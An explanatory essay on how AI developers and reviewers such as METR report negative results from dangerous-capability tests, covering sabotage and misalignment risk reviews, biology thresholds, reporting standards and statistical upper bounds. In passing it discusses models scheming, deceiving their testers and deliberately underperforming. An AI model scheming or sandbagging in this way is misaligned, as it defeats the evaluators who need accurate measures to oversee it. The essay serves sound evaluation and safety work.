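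This makes it risky to extend a conclusion to models that don't exist yet. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied this assessment to future models within a specified scope. Such an extension is safe only if the scope ends before the relevant abilities appear. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists as a limitation that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

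### When safety depends on what a model can't do

That 2026 report argued that, as of July, misalignment in Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophic harm. In October, METR staff reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

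METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR says the minor changes it made in response to Anthropic's comments did not affect its conclusions.

It can be reasonable to accept that the risk is low while rejecting much of the case for it, and a formula from Balesni and colleagues helps to explain why. It estimates the risk from scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, by multiplying three probabilities: that the model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. Suppose we know nothing about the first two and cautiously set both at 100%. If a scheming model would have only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, because it isn't capable enough, the total risk is at most 1%.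 If a more capable model raises that chance to 30%, the limit rises to 30% too, even if the evidence about the model's aims is no worse, because the developer can no longer rely on the model's lack of ability.

METR's own tests show how hard it has become to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly. It could not find one and said that doing so by testing alone would require more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks", because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research, and because the model's scores roughly fitted the trend of earlier models. This is a bounded claim, but much of its support comes from the trend,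 so a model that broke the trend could make it wrong.

By September the balance had shifted further away from tests. METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own for its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Such information is valuable because a developer knows a great deal about its model that outsiders can't find out in a fortnight. But a conclusion based on it is only as reliable as the developer's measurements and honesty.

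In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is compatible with METR's judgement in June, because a warning threshold should come well before full automation of AI research. But the threshold is useful only if people can tell when models have crossed it. METR published its doubts 16 weeks after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had already produced Mythos 5.1.

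## How should a report state what it could not rule out?

Most people who rely on findings like these see the report that a developer publishes with a new model, usually called a system card or model card, but never the test logs. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, complained that companies usually don't explain why their test results mean that a model is safe.

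OpenAI concluded in 2025 that its o3 model was close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. The model had matched or clearly beaten human experts on three of four biology tests and was approaching the top of the scale on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why a model with these scores still lacked the ability, or what scores would have changed its conclusion.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities of this kind, and published its scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the human scores. Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test. It also doesn't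 prove that Gemini was dangerous, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. But without the human scores, readers of DeepMind's report could not have known that the results needed explaining.

Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one set of biology tests had become too easy to rule anything out. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 omitted this and stated that the models were below the threshold on those tests.

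The number of attempts allowed can also change a score. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman admits to choosing especially bad examples of elicitation, so these examples can't show how common the problem was.

### What the audits found

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions and how the testers marked the answers. Reed and colleagues then applied the standard to the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025.

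Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. No developer fully described its elicitation or specified what results would have proved its conclusion wrong. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

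A detail as small as a test's question format can affect whether one model appears better than another. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which it had to pick one correct answer to each question, and o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used but did not warn readers that it might hide a difference.

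Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

Academic papers often omit more basic facts. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts they examined stated when the tests took place. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Of the full texts on such models, 21.2% stated whether this mode was on.

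They also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study in which GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, fails at medical diagnosis without tools or reasoning. The study's abstract concludes that language models can't diagnose patients, and a newspaper then reports that AI can't.

Gringras and Salahshoor also found that the median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, but they had to estimate the test date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the gap was only a third as large. The true gap is unknown, partly because so few papers report when they tested their models.

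### How Anthropic worded its biology judgement

Anthropic's reports from 2026 are more open about uncertainty. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity, in Anthropic's view, limits the development of novel weapons.

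In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either, "with some uncertainty". Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a more specific reason. The new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic may not have applied exactly the same standard in June and September, because it updated its threshold for novel weapons in between.

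The November judgement on Mythos 5.2 drew on the biology exercise in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Other results from that exercise, which Mowshowitz quotes, were more impressive. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But the model kept citing research that was only superficially relevant and exaggerating the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new or important.

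This is much more useful than "we found no evidence of CB-2 capabilities" because readers learn what limited the model and so what to look for in the next one. They still can't tell how close this model came to the threshold, or whether an estimate of 30 days saved or a feasibility score of 6 would have been enough to cross it. The estimated time saved nearly doubled between two models released about two months apart, and both were below the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

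Mowshowitz also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the typical failings of these models, and isn't convinced that Anthropic's method would reveal this in advance. That doubt seems justified, because the exercise tested the teams' software as well as the model. A program that reliably checked a model's claims of novelty might remove one of the disqualifying weaknesses without any new model. Anthropic could partly address this by making each weakness an explicit condition of its judgement, which would then lapse as soon as anyone found a way to correct one of them.

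Repeating the exercise after every such improvement would be slow. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the assessment depends heavily on tests that require a lot of human work. To MCNAIR's knowledge, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May.

Anthropic already adds protections before a model clearly reaches CB-2, so *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-2 as a red line and adding warning levels below it, based on which bottlenecks a model reduces. In an unclear case, a developer could then report that a model had passed the second of four levels, which would show readers how close it was to CB-2.

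### What chemists write when they find nothing

A laboratory that finds no lead in drinking water reports that the level is below the limit of detection, and gives that limit, instead of saying the water contains no lead.

To work out the limit, chemists first measure lead-free water many times. The readings vary a little, with a standard deviation σ. The chemists then decide to count a sample as containing lead only if its reading is more than 1.645σ above the average for lead-free water, which would happen by chance only 5% of the time. But if a sample's true level were exactly at that line, its reading would fall below the line half the time. The limit of detection is therefore about twice as high, at 3.29σ, where the test would miss the lead only 5% of the time. (This assumes that the readings follow a bell curve and vary equally at both levels.)

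If σ is 0.1 micrograms per litre, the detection limit is about 0.33. A result of "below 0.33" is reassuring if the legal maximum is 5, but not if concern starts at 0.1. Readers can work this out without knowing anything about the instrument. AI testers can report a series of failures in a similar way, such as "success rate below 8% in this set-up".

The chemists' number is more trustworthy, however, because they can add a known amount of lead to some of the same water and check that the instrument finds it. AI testers usually have to check their method on a reference model that resembles the one they are testing.

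Another useful practice, which some archaeologists have proposed, is to record confirmed absences. Much of the digging in Britain now takes place ahead of building work, so archaeologists often excavate land and confirm that it contains no remains. On a map that shows only discoveries, those fields look the same as fields that nobody has dug. Recording the absences would help archaeologists see patterns of human activity across a whole landscape.

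AI developers could keep the same kind of record by logging every failed test with its date and set-up. A later tester could then see whether ten models had failed on a practice network or whether nobody had tried it.

### What existing standards ask for

Under STREAM's most useful criterion for negative findings, developers get full marks only if they state which scores would rule a capability in or out, justify those scores, and disclose whether they chose them before the test. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert, because undergraduates score 60% and the real work is harder. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that it can.

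STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could run a very poor test and still get full marks for describing it well, though readers could at least see that the test was poor.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, goes further in some respects. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security agree to try as hard to elicit a model's abilities as realistic attackers would, and to reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers. They must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for releasing the model, though the public may see only a summary.

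Government institutes have also published their methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes joint hacking tests by AISI, the AI Office and Australia. They gave two models ten attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens, a command line and Python. They then analysed the scores with a statistical model designed for grouped results. Readers can use these details to calculate an upper bound on the success rate after a failure, and to see that 2.5 million tokens is a small budget for hacking tasks.

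The table compares what a negative finding should state with the items on STREAM's checklist.

| A negative finding should state | STREAM's checklist |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, and the threshold for concern | Asks for the capability, the threat, and the scores that would rule the capability in or out |
| Which routes to harm the testers tried and which they didn't | Asks what threat each test is relevant to, but not for a list of untested routes |
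| The number of tasks and runs, and the resulting upper bound | Asks for the number of items and runs and a measure of uncertainty |
| The effort spent on elicitation, and whether scores were still rising | Asks for the methods, but not whether scores were still rising |
| The result of a positive control | No item, though a human baseline can show that the task is possible |
| Any signs that the model held back | No item |
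| What would make the result invalid | No item, though it asks for predictions of near-term performance |
| When the testers will test again | No item |
| What result would have changed the conclusion | Asks for this, and whether the developer registered it in advance |

Some recent reports include parts of this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests by Irregular in which Reflection's Beam model succeeded on 43% to 60% of individual hacking tasks, depending on the category, but completed no full attack scenario. Irregular concluded that the model "in its tested form" did not materially change the threat from cyberattacks. That qualifier is useful because someone may later give Beam better tools. But the summary doesn't give the number of scenarios or attempts, so readers can't calculate an upper bound.

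METR (2026) published its findings on Mythos 5.2 in November but dated them to 23 September. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It explained what access it had and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. It also directed readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information, so a reader who found only the older page would know it was out of date.

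### A weak sentence and a full one

Suppose that a model has made 15 attempts at each of 20 hacking tasks and failed every time. Its developer might write: "We found no evidence that Model A can take over company networks." That would be true. A full statement might look like this, with invented details:

> We tested whether Model A, with its cyber safeguards off, could take over a small company network without human help. Before testing, we decided that a success rate of 1% or more would concern us. Our tests do not rule out a rate that high. Between 2 and 20 March, the model made 15 attempts on each of 20 practice networks and failed all 300. A single confirmed takeover would have led us to conclude that it has this ability. Attempts on the same network tend to end the same way, so we count the 300 as about 38 independent attempts, using the correlation we measured in an earlier model (0.5).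 The model's success rate on similar networks, with these tools, could still be as high as about 8% (95% upper bound). Each attempt had 50 million tokens, and the model was still making progress when they ran out. Two engineers spent three weeks improving its prompts and tools but did not train it further. A stronger model took over all 20 networks with the same tools and token limit. We read Model A's reasoning in 60 attempts. The reasoning often mentioned being tested and never mentioned failing on purpose, but this does not prove that the model performed as well as it could. We did not test networks with active defenders, industrial equipment, or attacks in which a person guides the model. This result no longer applies if we change the model, if its weights leave our servers, or if new tools clearly improve its scores on easier networks. We will test again by 20 June in any case.

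Both versions describe the same 300 failures, but most readers of the short one would think the developer had ruled out the ability. The developer's threshold was 1%, but its tests could rule out only rates above 8%. An attacker with an 8% chance against each of 20 unrelated companies would have about an 81% chance of getting into at least one.

Writing the calculation down also helps the developer plan further tests. With the same correlation, lowering the bound to 1% would take about 160 networks at 15 attempts each, or 2,400 attempts in total. One attempt on each of 299 networks would achieve the same bound. The second plan needs an eighth of the attempts but nearly twice as many networks, so the choice depends on whether computing time or new networks cost more.

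The bound also depends on the positive control. If the stronger model had taken over only 17 of the networks, the other three might be impossible to break into, and Model A's failures on them would not be evidence that it lacks the capability. Excluding those three networks would raise the bound to about 9%.

The sentence about effort matters because small shortcomings add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example in which nine features of a set-up each limit a model to 95% of its ability. If the losses multiply, the model performs at only 63%. They acknowledge that real losses interact, so the figure is illustrative, but a tester who considers each shortcut harmless could still measure performance far below the model's best.

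Three months is an arbitrary interval, and a trial with human participants may take longer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using data from older models to predict how much a new model would increase people's ability to cause harm, given its benchmark scores. Researchers could then run new trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted effect exceeds a limit set in advance. This would save a lot of time as long as progress stayed regular. It would work worst for the sudden change that worries Mowshowitz, because data from past models would not predict it, so the spot checks would still be necessary.

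### Is it wise to publish so much?

Little in the sample statement would help attackers. Knowing that the upper bound is 8%, or that the next test is in June, doesn't help anyone break into a network. The sensitive parts are the prompts and tools that worked best, and an exact list of untested attacks. A developer can keep those private and describe the untested attacks in broad terms, such as "industrial equipment".

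McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out sensitive details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms this in the published report. They also allow heavy redaction of sample questions. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI institutes to keep restricted registers where researchers record their plans, with an independent review before they collect any data. A developer could then prove, without publishing the whole plan, that it had chosen its threshold in advance. These arrangements require readers to trust the institute, so it should explain what it checked. A statement that it tried to improve on the prompts and couldn't is much stronger assurance than a statement that it has seen them.

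A more serious objection is that reporting takes time, and companies often test models under pressure to release them. McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep the burden small by asking mainly for information that a developer already has. They wrote sample answers, found that many criteria take only a few sentences, and supplied a three-page template. My longer list would cost more if developers had to do everything on it, because positive controls and hundreds of new networks are expensive. But a developer who skips a test can report that in one short sentence, such as "We ran no positive control."

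The last worry is that every report would sound alarming. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a given harmful ability, and the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave. If every developer copied that warning into every report, readers would soon skip it, as they skip the side effects listed on a packet of aspirin.

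Numerical upper bounds help distinguish between models. Upper bounds of 8% and 0.1% both mean that the testers couldn't rule the ability out completely, but they warrant very different precautions. Developers can also put the conclusion first, as the sample statement does, so that busy readers don't have to search for it.

A company that honestly reports an upper bound of 8% may look worse than a competitor that writes "no evidence", even if the competitor made only five attempts and could not exclude a success rate of 45%. As long as disclosure is voluntary, each company has a reason to stay vague. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for academic papers, and want journal editors to enforce it and funders to require it for grants. System cards have no outside editor, so regulators or large customers would have to require the same details from every developer.
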